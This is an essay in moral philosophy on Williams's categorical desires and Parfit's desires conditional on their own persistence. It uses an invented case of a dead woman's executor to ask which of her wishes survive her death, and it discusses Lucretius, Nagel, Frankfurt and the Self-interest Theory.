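# Conditional and categorical desires, and which preferences outlast the person who had them

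## What has to be decided when the person who wanted something is gone

A conditional desire applies only if some condition holds. Someone may want dinner tonight on the assumption that she will be alive to be hungry, or want a walk this evening only if she still feels like one then. A categorical desire does not assume that the person will be alive, so it can help her decide whether to go on living. Philosophers drew such distinctions to ask why death is bad and what people have reason to do, but the distinctions also have a practical use. When a person dies, goes missing or loses the capacity to decide, somebody else often has to work out which of her preferences still hold. Death ends some preferences, frustrates others, and leaves others that can still be satisfied or frustrated years later.

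### An invented case

Suppose that a woman called Mara dies suddenly one afternoon in her fifties. Mara is an invention, though her wants are ordinary enough. On the day of her death she wanted:

- pain relief, if she lives into her eighties;
- to see her daughter graduate;
- that her daughter do well;
- to finish, herself, the book she was writing about a river;
- that nobody dam the river;
- a swim that night, if she still felt like it;
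- burial beside her husband;
- a monthly gift to a fund that protects the river, for which she had given her bank a standing instruction (an order that the bank carries out repeatedly until someone withdraws it).

Her executor, the person who settles her affairs, is a friend who would like to do right by her. The obvious rule, to do what she wanted, is little help to him because, read literally, it covers the swim as much as the burial. If he decides instead that death ended all eight wants, he has no reason even to ask where her husband's grave is, which few people would accept.

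The executor faces other difficulties as soon as he tries to act. A colleague of Mara's offers to finish the book from her notes, and he cannot tell whether this would give Mara part of what she wanted or none of it. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg noticed the same ambiguity about his own work in his 1977 essay *Harm and Self-Interest*, where he wrote that his interest in producing an excellent book is not fully met when somebody else produces one. Mara's monthly gift is also still leaving her account because nobody has told the bank to stop it, and the same money could help her daughter through university. Both uses serve something on the list, but before the executor can weigh them, he needs to know whether both wants still count or only one.

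Sorting Mara's wants by subject is a reasonable first guess at which ones survive her, but it doesn't settle the question. Feinberg suggests something close to this approach. On his account, most of a person's self-regarding interests, such as those in her own achievements and enjoyments, die with her, while her interests in her reputation, in the triumph of a cause or in the flourishing of people she loves can survive. Two of Mara's wants concern her daughter and three concern the river, but the wants in each group may not all survive her. Her wish about burial concerns her own body, which sounds self-regarding, yet nobody could have carried it out while she was alive.

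### Fulfilment and felt satisfaction

In one sense, nothing can satisfy the dead. Feinberg explains this sense with a distinction that W. D. Ross drew in 1939 between fulfilment and satisfaction. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes into existence. Satisfaction is the pleasant experience a person normally has when she believes that her want has come true. But many philosophers call a desire satisfied when it is fulfilled in Ross's sense. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, for example, counts a desire as satisfied if and only if its object obtains, whatever anybody feels. To avoid confusion, the experience is better called felt satisfaction.

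Fulfilment and felt satisfaction usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person may reach a goal she has pursued for years and feel only tired or disappointed. She may also feel satisfied because she falsely believes she has succeeded. If a newspaper had wrongly reported, a week before Mara's death, that the government had dropped its plans for a dam, she would have gone to bed happy, but the river would have been no safer. Similarly, a placid person can lose what she wanted without much distress, and a false report can distress someone whose plans are going well.

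Feinberg argues that people care mostly about fulfilment. Felt satisfaction depends on believing that one has got what one wanted. If people valued the things they want only as a means to that satisfaction, he reasons, they could never feel it, because there would be nothing for it to be a response to. The argument is persuasive for a want like Mara's about the dam, but less so for wanting a swim, where enjoyment is a large part of what anyone would be after.

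The philosopher Derek Parfit, who commented on the essay, persuaded Feinberg to qualify the claim. Feinberg says everyone would agree that when a person will never be in a position to know whether her want has come true, the important thing is that it does. This is much less clear when she expects that getting what she wants will actively disappoint her, though Feinberg wonders whether the want could even survive that expectation. The dead will never know, so their wants belong in the first group. But "everyone" is too strong, because a hedonist, who holds that only experiences are good or bad for people, would deny that an outcome nobody ever hears of does the person any good.

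Whether a desire is fulfilled depends on what happens in the world, not on whether anyone knows about it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the example of a parent in exile who can never learn what becomes of his children. One of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, and he tried to give them a good education and sound habits. One child is left unemployable by this education, another has a breakdown and another becomes a petty thief, in part because of mistakes the parent made. His desire is unfulfilled, even though he feels no disappointment.

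Parfit argues that a desire can also be fulfilled or frustrated after the person who had it has died. He changes one detail of the story, so that the children's lives go wrong only after the parent's death. If asked beforehand, the parent would have said he wanted to be a successful parent even after he died, so the timing makes no difference to what he wanted. His death guarantees that he will never find out what happened, but his exile had already guaranteed that.

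Later events can determine whether a desire comes true without altering the past. Heathwood illustrates this with a smoker who announces that today's cigarette is her last. Whether she is right depends on what she does over the coming years. If she lights another in five years' time, today's was not her last, but the later cigarette has not changed the past. Similarly, whether a desire about the future comes true depends on events that have not yet happened, some of which may occur after the death of the person who had it.

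The step from exile to death is harder to justify if the conclusion is that the later events are *bad for* the parent. An exiled parent still exists, but a dead one does not, on the usual assumption that there is no afterlife. As Heathwood points out, someone can accept that unfelt events harm the living and still doubt that anything harms the dead, because no one is left to be harmed. That doubt is about whether fulfilment is good for the parent, and is consistent with her desire being fulfilled or frustrated after she dies.

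### What fulfilment is worth: the desire-fulfilment theory

According to the desire-fulfilment theory, a person's life goes better the more her desires are fulfilled, whether or not she knows they are fulfilled. The unrestricted version counts all her desires, while the version Parfit calls the Success Theory counts only those about her own life. The theory's main rivals are hedonism and the objective list theory, on which certain things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

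According to Parfit, if an avalanche kills one of the exile's children, the Success Theory does not count this against the exile's own life. He badly wanted the child to flourish, but that desire was about the child. The theory does count the failures that resulted from his mistakes, because he wanted to be a good parent and was not.

An executor can use the idea of fulfilment without accepting any of these theories, because whether somebody dams the river is a question of fact. Philosophers disagree about whether a dam would make Mara's life worse, but the executor can make many of the necessary decisions without resolving that disagreement.

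### Three questions that people run together

A principal is a person on whose behalf someone or something else acts. Mara was her bank's principal whenever it paid the monthly gift, and in a looser sense she is still the principal of the friend who settles her affairs. Anyone acting for a principal who can no longer answer for herself faces three questions:

1. Does the desire still apply?
2. Does it have a claim on anyone?
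3. Who may act on it?

Whether a desire still applies once the person is gone depends on what she wanted and what had to be true for her to want it. The fact that a desire still applies does not create a duty to fulfil it. Feinberg remarks that however intensely football fans want their team to win, few have a real stake in the victory unless they have bet on it. If one such fan dies at half-time, his team can still win, but the players do not owe him a victory.

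A desire has a claim on someone if that person has a reason or a duty to bring about what was desired. Heathwood discusses a man, Zed, who has made clear that he wants to be cremated. Most people would think it wrong to bury him instead, and one explanation is that burial would harm him. Another is that the people who bury him might be breaking a promise, violating his rights or dealing with his property without his consent. The fact that burial is against his wishes may itself be a reason not to bury him. So even if nothing can harm the dead, their wishes may still have a claim on the living. A promise might even bind somebody after the desire behind it has lapsed. If Mara's executor had sworn to her that he would keep up the payments to the river fund, he would have to take that promise into account whatever he concluded about her desire.

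Who may act on a dead person's wish is a question of authority, separate from whether the wish still applies and how strong a reason it gives. According to the Law Commission's *Rights and obligations relating to funerary methods, funerals and remains*, a person's decisions about what happens to her body after death are not currently binding in England and Wales, although others may give them some weight. Other rules determine who has the right to decide. The Commission, which reviews the law and recommends reforms, began work on both issues in early 2026 and, according to its *New Funerary Methods*, intends to publish a report and a draft Bill by mid-2028. For now, Mara's wish to be buried beside her husband could apply in full and give the people close to her a strong moral reason to respect it, without binding whoever has the legal right to decide.

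Familiar arguments go wrong by treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. "She's dead, so she can't mind" is true of felt satisfaction, but people offer it as proof that her wish has no claim on them. "The law doesn't oblige us" may be correct about authority without settling whether the wish still applies. Mara's executor may well have the power to stop the monthly gift, but he can't infer from that whether she would have wanted it to continue.

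### Where the tests come from, and the order of the decision

Distinctions drawn by two philosophers can help decide whether a desire still applies. In a 1973 essay on death and immortality, Bernard Williams separated desires that a person has only on the assumption of being alive from categorical desires, which give her a reason to go on living. Gorman (2016) illustrates the first kind with a wish to keep wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, which gives one no reason to try to live that long. In 1984, Parfit separated desires that a person wants fulfilled only if she still has them from desires without that condition. Neither philosopher was writing for executors, and Parfit set aside the desires of the dead, though he called them morally interesting, because his subject was whether a living person can rationally ignore what she used to want.

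Someone deciding on Mara's behalf can apply Williams's test and Parfit's to each of her desires, then state as exactly as possible what she wanted and on what condition. If a desire still applies, he next has to ask whether it has a claim on anyone. It is worth searching for evidence of the condition Mara attached only after that, since letters and recollections are of little help until he knows what they are supposed to establish. What he finds may well lead him to restate the desire. Before acting, he also has to be sure that she is dead and not merely missing or incapacitated, since a missing woman may come home and want her swim.

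## Asking whether a desire gives a reason to go on living: Williams's test

A desire passes Williams's test if it could help a person decide to stay alive. Mara's wish to finish her book could well have done so. Her wish for pain relief in her eighties could not, because she wanted the relief only if she lived long enough to need it. Her executor can't use this test alone to conclude that whatever Mara lived for is still in force and everything else is over. Williams drew the distinction to answer an ancient argument about death, and it concerns the part a desire plays in a living person's choice. A desire can matter a great deal to that choice and still have no force after the person dies.

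### The reply to Lucretius

The Roman poet Lucretius, who put Epicurus's philosophy into verse in the first century BC, held that death is nothing to us. The University of Notre Dame's teaching notes *Is immortality desirable?* quote his reasoning in translation. He argues that a man can suffer grief and pain only if he exists at the time. Death ends his existence, so a dead man cannot be wretched, and it makes no difference to him whether he ever lived. On this view, anyone who dreads being dead overlooks the fact that she won't exist then.

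Williams answered in *The Makropulos case* (1973), which began as a lecture in a series on the immortality of the soul. He wanted to show that it is reasonable to regard death as an evil, other things being equal, and also that living for ever would be intolerable. His argument for the first claim starts with a living person and what she wants:

1. If a person wants something, then to that extent she has a reason to resist whatever would stop her getting it.
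2. Death would stop her getting many of the things she wants.
3. So, to that extent, she has a reason to resist death.

"To that extent" leaves room for stronger reasons against living on, such as a future of unbearable pain. On her last morning, Mara had a reason to step back from a speeding car because she wanted to see her daughter graduate. She didn't have to picture herself dead and disappointed to have that reason. She had it while she was alive, so it stands even if Lucretius is right that nobody is left to suffer afterwards.

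A follower of Lucretius can still object that wants do not work this way. Someone who wants coffee tomorrow morning wants it on the assumption that she will be alive then. If she dies in the night, she has not missed her coffee in the way she would have if the jar had been empty. Williams considers the suggestion that all wants are like this, so that when a person dies "all bets are off". In that case a person's wants could never give them a reason to avoid death, because they would want each thing only on the assumption that they were going to live.

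Williams replies with the case of someone who is thinking rationally about suicide because of some evil she expects. She considers what lies ahead and decides to live through it. Williams argues that some desire must lead her to go on, and that this desire can't depend on the assumption that she will be alive, because it settles whether she will be. He calls a desire that can settle this question categorical. Scripter (2024), in *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living*, illustrates the point with wants that would not be among the person's reasons for staying alive, such as wanting to drink coffee, light a cigarette or wash the dishes in the sink. Those reasons might include her friends or her unfinished work.

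One person who rationally decides to live for the sake of something she wants is enough to defeat the suggestion, because it was about *all* wants. A critic could say that she goes on living out of duty, or because she thinks human life is valuable, and not because of any desire. That would be a problem for Williams's account of motivation, but it wouldn't save Lucretius's argument, because she would still have a reason to live that didn't depend on assuming she would go on living.

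Most people never calculate whether to go on living, and Williams remarks that the question whether life is desirable gets its best answer "in never being asked at all". He thinks these people still have many categorical desires, and that these desires are why the question doesn't come up. If a happy person's desires all rested on the assumption that she would be alive, they could not stop her from questioning that assumption.

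Williams is more doubtful about the bare desire to stay alive. He grants that humanity would wither if the drive to keep going were not stronger than any reasons people can see for it. But if someone is weighing reasons to decide whether to live, it doesn't help her to observe that she would like to. She has to want something else, even if only to have new desires later and satisfy them. The same applies to anyone acting for the dead. Mara probably wanted to live, as most people do, but that doesn't help her executor decide what to do about the river or the grave.

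Thomas Nagel had answered Lucretius differently three years earlier, in his essay "Death". He argued that a misfortune need not be something its victim experiences, and that death is a misfortune because it deprives a person of the goods that more life would have brought her. On that account, the size of her loss does not depend on what she wanted. Williams, by contrast, holds that she has reason to regard her possible death as a misfortune only because she has categorical desires, and that other people can see it as one by looking at things from her point of view. Nagel can therefore call death a loss to someone who has stopped caring about anything but would have enjoyed another ten years, while Williams's argument gives no ground for doing so.

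Williams then used categorical desires to argue against immortality. Elina Makropulos, the heroine of an opera by Janáček, has taken an elixir and lived for some 300 years at the biological age of 42, and she refuses a second dose because nothing interests her any longer. Williams thinks anyone would end up like her, in a state that Hauskeller's *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021) describes as indifference to the world and to oneself. If an immortal's character stays the same, she eventually uses up everything that could matter to someone with that character. If it keeps changing, her desires in the distant future will have too little to do with her present ones for her to look forward to that future. Gorman doubts that this must happen to everybody. Someone who wants to paint the best picture she has ever painted can succeed and then want the same thing again, although Gorman adds that nobody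 has much reason to believe that they themselves could go on like this for ever.

### What keeps a person going

Williams returned to the distinction in "Persons, Character and Morality", an essay in his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*. There he describes ground projects, which are closely bound up with a person's existence and to a significant degree give her life its meaning. Williams says a person normally has a network of projects, and her life would lose its meaning only if she lost all or most of them. If one fails, she need not think of suicide, because other things, or just the hope of them, may keep her going.

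Suppose a friend tells the executor that Mara would have been content to live without finishing her book. That may be true, but it doesn't show that her desire to finish it was conditional on her being alive, since she also had her daughter and the river to live for. A desire is categorical if she could have counted it as a reason to live, even as one reason among many.

The word "project" suggests a task with an end, and Susan Wolf has complained that it fits relationships badly, since people rarely take on a friendship as a task to complete. Scripter replies that Williams plainly meant to include relationships, because he uses the idea to explain why a man may save his own partner before a stranger. Piper points out in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that ground projects may also be altruistic, or may require a person to sacrifice herself.

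Harry Frankfurt rejects Williams's whole account. Scripter reports his view that Williams describes people who are seriously depressed and have no natural vitality, while everyone else already intends to go on living and looks for worthwhile projects to avoid boredom. Frankfurt's best evidence is that when someone fights off an attacker, we can see that she had a reason to do it without asking what projects she had.

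Frankfurt is probably right that an impulse to live keeps most people alive from day to day, and Williams had largely conceded this when he wrote about the drive to keep alive. They differ over how someone who had come to doubt whether she should live could answer that doubt. Scripter defends Williams on this point, arguing that the impulse to live may sustain many lives without giving a person in despair any answer. He also notes that Frankfurt's own theory of meaning relies on the final ends that people acquire by loving things, and these look much like ground projects. Yet Scripter does not think that projects are the only source of meaning. Drawing on the Japanese philosopher Masahiro Morioka, he argues that people whose projects have collapsed sometimes discover, through the suffering that follows, an unexpected joy in being alive.

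If Frankfurt and Morioka are even partly right, a person may have had good reason to live even if no one could name much that she lived for. An executor who finds no grand project among a dead woman's papers should not conclude that all her desires were conditional on being alive.

### The same want on both lists

Writers on the distinction classify some desires differently. Lecture notes from Pomona College list enjoying a meal as a categorical desire, along with accomplishing something and seeing the Grand Canyon, and list breathing, getting a good night's sleep and not being in pain as conditional desires. In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (*Ergo*, 2021), Mitchell-Yellin counts the desire for a fine meal as conditional, like the desire for a nice vacation or a roof over one's head. His categorical examples include being a loving partner, fighting for justice and finishing one's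 book.

A desire for a meal can be conditional or categorical, depending on the person's attitude to the meal. Suppose one woman books a table for Friday because she will have to eat something that day and would rather eat well. Another woman is very ill, and her brother is about to open the restaurant he has talked about since they were children. She is determined to live until the opening night and eat there. The two women may order the same dish, so a description of the meal alone would not show how their desires differ. The first woman assumes she will be alive on Friday and wants a good dinner that evening. The second woman's desire to eat at the restaurant gives her a reason to stay alive until it opens.

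Connie Rosati points out, and Mitchell-Yellin takes up in a note, that the same thing, such as finishing one's book, can be the object of a conditional or a categorical desire. The two kinds of desire differ in what would satisfy them and in the part they play in the person's psychology. A retired man who writes to fill his mornings may want to finish his book on the assumption that he will go on living, whereas Mara, as her friends remember her, wanted time so that she could finish hers.

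A summary published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sorts the two kinds of desire by subject. It describes conditional desires as fleeting and often tied to biology, such as desires for food, shelter and sex, and categorical desires as something like life projects, around which people organise their self-worth. This is a fair description of typical cases but a poor definition. The desire to be free of pain can be a person's strongest and longest-lasting desire, yet it gives her no reason to be alive because, as the Pomona notes observe, someone who wanted only to avoid pain and suffering could achieve that by being dead.

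Attitudes also change, even when the thing wanted stays the same. Altshuler (2015), in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, calls the line between the two kinds of desire thin, and gives the example of a man who fervently wants a second date. After enough years of dating, a second date may become just another way to fill a Saturday night. Mara's executor therefore has to be careful with old evidence. A ten-year-old letter saying she is living for her book shows what the book meant to her then, but she could have kept working on it out of habit long after that stopped being true.

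Mitchell-Yellin's deeper worry is that desires may be unable to give someone a reason to go on living. A person can feel alienated from a desire, as an addict may from a craving, so a desire gives her a reason to live only if she identifies with it. Identifying with it can't just be a matter of having another desire, because one could ask whether she identifies with that desire too, and so on without end. Mitchell-Yellin proposes replacing desires with values. On his account, to value something is to be disposed to think it good, to respond to it emotionally, to see oneself as having reason for that response, and to be motivated to protect or promote it.

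He presents this as one workable account of valuing and does not claim to have shown that it is the correct one. Still, his proposal captures something that a list of wants leaves out. A man may crave a drink on the last night of his life as intensely as he has ever wanted anything, and be ashamed of the craving. Few of his friends would say that he had lived for it. They would more likely mention the garden he tended, even if he seldom felt a strong desire to weed it.

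### Two readings of "categorical"

A second reason writers disagree about meals is that they use the word "categorical" in two ways. *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) describes categorical desires as those that people want satisfied whether or not they are alive to experience it. The Pomona notes describe them as desires for things that one wants to be alive *for*, which give a person a reason to be alive because being alive is the only way to satisfy them.

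These definitions pick out different desires. Mara's wish that nobody dam the river fits the first, because she wanted the river left alone whether or not she was there to see it. It doesn't fit the second, because the river could run freely without her being alive. The desire to see the Grand Canyon fits the second definition but fits the first poorly, since nobody can see it while dead. *Morality and the Human Condition* gives a more extreme example, a rationally suicidal person's desire to be dead. This desire doesn't assume that she will be alive, and it gives her a reason not to go on living.

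Williams's own wording encourages both readings. He says that categorical desires do not depend on the assumption that the person will exist, and that they prevent her from questioning this assumption or answer the question if she raises it. The first claim concerns what the desire depends on, and the second concerns its effect on her. His argument shows that a desire with this effect must be independent of the assumption, because a desire that depended on her survival could not settle whether to go on living. But a desire can be independent of the assumption and still give her no reason to survive.

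The phrase "whether or not one is alive" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the person's *wanting* does not assume she will live, or that the thing she wants could *happen* without her. Mara's wish to finish the book herself is categorical in the first sense. Her desire to finish it was not conditional on her being alive, and death deprived her of something she wanted. But she could not finish it once she was dead. Only her wishes about the dam, her daughter's future and her burial were categorical in both senses. An executor who confuses the two senses will expect that the wish about the book, like the wish about the dam, can still be fulfilled after her death.

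Gorman avoids some of this trouble by adopting the formula that categorical desires are those whose objects complete the sentence "I want to stay alive so that I can …", for example caring for one's child or travelling the world. The formula suits an argument about whether to live for ever, but it leaves out most of what matters after a death, such as a desire that nobody dam the river, because "so that I can" requires the person herself to do or experience something.

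Gorman also notes that there are reasons to think one desire could be both conditional and categorical, but sets the worry aside and refers readers to Rosati and to a paper by Ben Bradley and Kris McDaniel. An overlap could arise if, for example, a grandmother wants to cook for her family every Sunday for as long as she lives. Her desire sounds conditional on being alive, but she might also regard those Sundays as one of the best reasons she has for living, which would make it categorical.

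We can remove the overlap by saying that she has two desires with the same object. She wants to cook on any Sunday that she is alive, and she wants there to be more such Sundays. Her death leaves the first with nothing to apply to and defeats the second. This seems the better description because it gives each desire its own condition, though she might have expressed both in a single remark at the table.

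When deciding which of a person's desires still hold after her death, it is safest to use "categorical" only for desires that do not assume she will be alive, and to ask separately how much reason to live each one gave her. Mara's wish to be buried beside her husband then counts as categorical, which is unobjectionable as long as nobody infers that she lived for it.

### Whether these desires explain why death is bad

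Much of the later literature concerns a stronger claim than Williams needed against Lucretius. Timmerman (2015), in *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views*, uses "categorical desire view" for the view that death is bad for a person because, and to the extent that, it thwarts her categorical desires. He combines the two readings by defining these as desires that are not conditional on her being alive but give her a reason to go on living to ensure that they are satisfied. He raises two objections to such views and favours deprivation views like Nagel's, which explain the badness of death by the goods the person would have had if she had not died when she did.

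The first concerns resuscitation. Suppose that a woman dies a bad death and that doctors could revive her but do not. Leaving her dead seems bad for her, but Timmerman argues that categorical desire views entail that it is not. This is presumably because her death has already thwarted her desires, and she has no new ones for the doctors to thwart. A deprivation view avoids this problem, since leaving her dead deprives her of years she would have enjoyed.

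His second objection is that categorical desire views cannot account for some cases in which it is good to prevent a person from coming into existence or from continuing to exist. If a child would suffer terribly from birth until an early death, it may well be good not to conceive the child. But an unconceived child has no desires, so a theory based on desires cannot explain why this would be good.

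Timmerman considers and rejects several replies on behalf of the categorical desire view. The most promising answer to the resuscitation case is that later events can settle whether an earlier desire is satisfied. If the woman wanted to bring up her son, her death defeats that desire only if she stays dead. The doctors help to defeat it by leaving her dead, even though she wants nothing at the time. But it counts desires she no longer has, so anyone who thinks a desire stops mattering once nobody has it will reject this answer.

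The best reply to the second objection is to make a weaker claim. Williams said that a person who wants something has *to that extent* a reason to resist death. He was describing one reason a living person can have, which is compatible with other reasons, including the badness of suffering, which would explain why it is good not to conceive the child. A defender who replies this way gives up the idea that thwarted desires are all that makes death bad. Timmerman was arguing against that idea, and his case looks strong.

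How we sort desires does not depend on the complete theory. Even if Nagel and Timmerman are right that Mara's death was bad for her because of the good years she lost, her desire to finish her book was still not conditional on her being alive, and she still wanted pain relief in her eighties only if she lived that long.

### Living for something and leaving it behind

Williams's test is still of limited use to the executor, because whether a desire gives someone a reason to live doesn't determine whether it can still be fulfilled after their death. The table shows both for six of Mara's wants, on the natural assumptions about what each meant to her.

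| What Mara wanted | Did she want it only on the assumption that she would be alive? | Did it give her a reason to go on living? | Could it still come about after her death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief, if she lives into her eighties | Yes | No | No |
| To see her daughter graduate | No | Yes | No |
| To finish the book herself | No | Yes | No |
| That her daughter do well | No | Yes, so far as Mara could help | Yes |
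| That nobody dam the river | No | A little, so far as she could campaign | Yes |
| Burial beside her husband | No | No | Yes, and only then |

A "yes" in the second column means that Mara wanted the thing only on the assumption that she would be alive, so nothing remains to be done about it after her death. For example, nobody needs to find a way to relieve the pain she might have had at eighty, because she died before then. We can conclude much less from a "no", because two of the five wants with that answer can no longer be fulfilled. The table leaves out the swim and the monthly gift because Mara may have attached conditions to them that are unrelated to being alive. For instance, she could have lost interest in the swim while in excellent health.

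The third and fourth columns vary independently. Finishing the book herself may have been one of Mara's strongest reasons to live, but it can no longer happen, whatever her colleague does with the notes. The strength of the desire makes no difference to this. If anything, the more she cared about writing the book *herself*, the less anyone else can now do to satisfy that desire.

The opposite combination, a desire that gives little reason to live but can be fulfilled after death, is just as common. A man who has spent a happy week in Venice may want the city to survive for another thousand years. There is little he can do about it, so the wish gives him hardly any reason to prolong his life, and it would be odd for him to mention it to a doctor who asked what he had to live for. But whether his wish comes true still depends on what happens to the city long after he is dead.

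For an engineer who works on the flood barriers, the same wish could be a ground project and a powerful reason to live, but it might also be a reason to die. Williams saw no contradiction in dying for a ground project, because if the project really requires a person's death, surviving would only mean living on with it unfulfilled. If the engineer drowns while closing a gate in a storm, her reason to go on living ends with her, but the city's fate is still as undecided as it is for the tourist.

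## Asking whether a desire was meant to outlast itself: Parfit's test

Mara wanted a swim on the night she died, if she still felt like it. If she had lived, come home tired at nine and wanted only a bath, she could have stayed in without missing anything she wanted. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit similarly imagines wanting to swim when the Moon rises, but only if he still wants to then. He calls such desires "implicitly conditional on their own persistence", and thinks it obvious that a person can ignore them once they are past.

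Mara stated her condition, but most people leave it unspoken, which is why Parfit says "implicitly". If a man tells his wife at breakfast that he wants fish for dinner but later stops wanting it, he would be puzzled if she served it just because he had wanted it that morning.

Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, states the condition more exactly. A person's desire about a later time is conditional on its own persistence if she wants it fulfilled only if she still has it at that time. If she has lost the desire by then, it is cancelled, and nothing can satisfy or frustrate it. Asker borrows the example of Chris, who for years wanted to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday. In the week before, his tastes change, and on the day his friends play the easy listening he now prefers. They satisfy his new desire, but they also frustrate the old one unless it was conditional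 on its own persistence.

Death also cancels this kind of desire. By nightfall Mara wanted nothing, so her executor needn't consider the swim. But a desire can depend on a person being alive without depending on its own persistence. A man who watched his father gamble away the family house may want his children to keep him out of casinos when he is old, even if he begs to go. His desire applies only while he is alive, and especially when he no longer shares it.

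### The swim and the stranger on the train

Parfit explains why so many everyday desires are conditional on their own persistence. People want many things because they expect to feel satisfied if they get them or distressed if they don't. After they stop wanting such a thing, neither getting it nor missing it would affect them in this way, so they have little reason to want it now for a time when they will no longer want it.

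He is right to claim this only for many such desires. Some people dread the cold water every time but enjoy themselves once they are in. If Mara had been one of them, she might have told a friend to drag her to the river however much she complained. Her desire would still have been for pleasure, but it would have depended on whether she could enjoy the swim, not on whether she still felt like going at nine o'clock.

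There is no such general reason to assume that other desires are conditional on their own persistence. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her life's ambitions and how she rates her chances. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. He wants her to succeed even if it happens years from now, when he will no longer be thinking of her. If his desire were conditional in this way, he would want her to succeed only if she did so before he forgot about her.

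Mara's monthly gift to the river fund could fit either example. She may have given because she enjoyed being a giver, in which case she might have wanted the payments to continue only while she enjoyed making them. Or she may have given because the river needed protecting, in which case her losing interest would have been no more relevant than Parfit's losing interest in the stranger.

### Putting the question to oneself

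A person can tell conditional desires from categorical ones by asking, "Do I want this even if I later stop wanting it?" If the answer is no, the desire is conditional on its own persistence. Parfit asks himself this about a lifelong wish to save Venice and answers yes.

Someone who answers yes can still care about her own later attitude. Asker's example is a woman who wants to remain a Buddhist in old age. She would prefer to be glad of it then, but she wants to remain one even if she isn't. Her desire can also change after she answers yes, because the answer describes the desire she has at the time. She may answer yes at twenty, convert to Christianity at forty, and then want, just as unconditionally, to be a Christian when she is old.

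Sometimes people foresee a change in their desires and oppose it. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, mentions people who want to give money to Oxfam in the future, even if by then they have become too selfish to want to. It would be absurd to say this desire lapses when they become selfish, since they hope to guard against that selfishness.

### Desires about what happens after death

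Parfit's clearest examples of desires without the condition are those that some people have about what will happen after they are dead. His argument concerns someone who, like him, expects no afterlife, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. He believes that his death will be the end of him, so he believes that he will have no desires afterwards.
2. If his desire about some later event were conditional on its persisting until that event, he would believe that the condition could not be met.
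3. He has the desire all the same.
4. So the desire is not conditional on its own persistence.

The argument works only for people with that belief. A man who expects to watch his roses from heaven may want his son to tend them only for as long as he himself enjoys seeing them. The third step also assumes that the person is thinking clearly. Someone planning a magnificent funeral may be imagining that she will be there to enjoy the music. If that pleasure was all she wanted, her desire depends on a condition that will fail, and she has not noticed. Lucretius describes a similar mistake. The argument seems sound for anyone who knows she will not be there and still wants the music.

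Parfit says that a desire about what happens after a person's death cannot be conditional on lasting until it is fulfilled. It could still be conditional on the person's not changing her mind while she is alive. If Mara had remarried at sixty and come to want a grave beside her second husband, she would hardly have wanted her friends to insist on the first grave because she had once asked for it. Asked whether she wanted burial beside her first husband even if she ceased to want it, she might have said no if she took "ceased" to mean changing her mind and yes if she took it to mean dying.

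Her executor would therefore be safer asking the question twice, once about a change of mind and once about death. A desire that she would have given up by changing her mind may still hold after she dies. Many of the wishes that people write into their wills are probably like this, since people expect to be able to revise a will while they are alive and expect it to take effect after they die.

### Venice, with its saviour dead and then alive

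One of Parfit's strongest desires is that Venice never be destroyed. He supposes that a flood destroys it after his death. His desire did not depend on his continuing to have it, so his death does not cancel it, and the flood frustrates it. In a second version, he has also worked for fifty years to save the city. The flood frustrates his desire in both versions, but on the Success Theory it is bad for him only in the second, because of that work.

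Because his question is about the living, Parfit then changes the example to keep the man alive. For fifty years this man works to save Venice and makes regular payments to the Venice Preservation Fund. Throughout, his two strongest desires are that the city be saved and that he be one of its saviours, and he wants both to come true even if he later stops wanting them. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring what happens to Venice. Parfit asks whether the man, who has a few years left to live, still has a reason to pay.

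He has an obvious reason to stop paying, because he could spend the money on what he wants now. It is less clear whether his old desires give him any reason to continue. They were strong, he had them for most of his life, and he expressly did not want them to lapse if he lost interest. Another payment might still help to fulfil them, but no one, including him, now wants it made on his behalf.

Mara was in neither position. Her payments resemble his, but she stopped caring about the river only because she died. A friend might argue that even a living donor may cancel a gift once he has lost interest, but that does not show that Mara lost interest.

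### The trouble for the Self-interest Theory

Parfit used these cases in an argument about rationality. According to the Self-interest Theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself over her whole life. If the desire-fulfilment theory is right about what is best for her, she has most reason to do what will best fulfil *all* her desires, whenever she has them. Parfit contrasts this with the Present-aim Theory, on which a person's reasons come from what she wants now or, in the version he takes most seriously, from her present desires that are not irrational.

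On both theories, a person may rationally ignore desires that are not hers. A Present-aim Theorist can add that she may now ignore desires that are not hers *now*. The Self-interest Theorist has to resist this, typically by saying that it matters a great deal who has a desire, but not when they have it. This neutrality about time is attractive when the theorist tells a young man to save for his old age, but much less so in the case of Venice.

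Parfit gives no figures, but invented ones show the difficulty. Suppose a desire's weight is its strength, on a scale of ten, multiplied by the number of years the person has it. The old man's wish to save Venice, at strength eight for fifty years, scores 400, while his new passion, at strength ten for his remaining five years, scores 50. Other ways of combining strength and duration would give other figures, but if both count and timing doesn't, fifty years of devotion may well outweigh anything he could want in the time he has left. The theorist would then have to say that he acts irrationally if he stops paying, even though he doesn't want to pay and never will again.

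Rønnow-Rasmussen gives an example with the same odd result. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister was once strongly against selling, but she recently changed her mind and is now mildly in favour. If strength alone decides between a past preference and a present one, Tom should keep the house because of his sister's earlier objection, even though she would now rather he sold it.

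The Self-interest Theorist can avoid these results by allowing people to ignore their past desires. But if the only reason for ignoring them is that they are past, the theory is no longer neutral about time. Parfit then asks why a person who may ignore what she used to want, because she doesn't want it now, must give full weight to what she will want but doesn't want yet. He concludes that without neutrality about time, the theorist needs a new explanation of why present and future desires count equally, and that it may be hard to find.

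One possible reason to discount past desires is that, unlike future ones, they can no longer be fulfilled. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this because fulfilment requires only that the desired event occur, and Venice can be saved long after somebody has stopped wanting it to be. Another possible reason is that only fulfilling present and future desires can bring felt satisfaction. That is true, and it may explain much of the reluctance to count the old man's desires. But anyone who accepts the desire-fulfilment theory must reject this reason because, as Rønnow-Rasmussen points out, it would also give no weight to present desires about things the person will never hear of.

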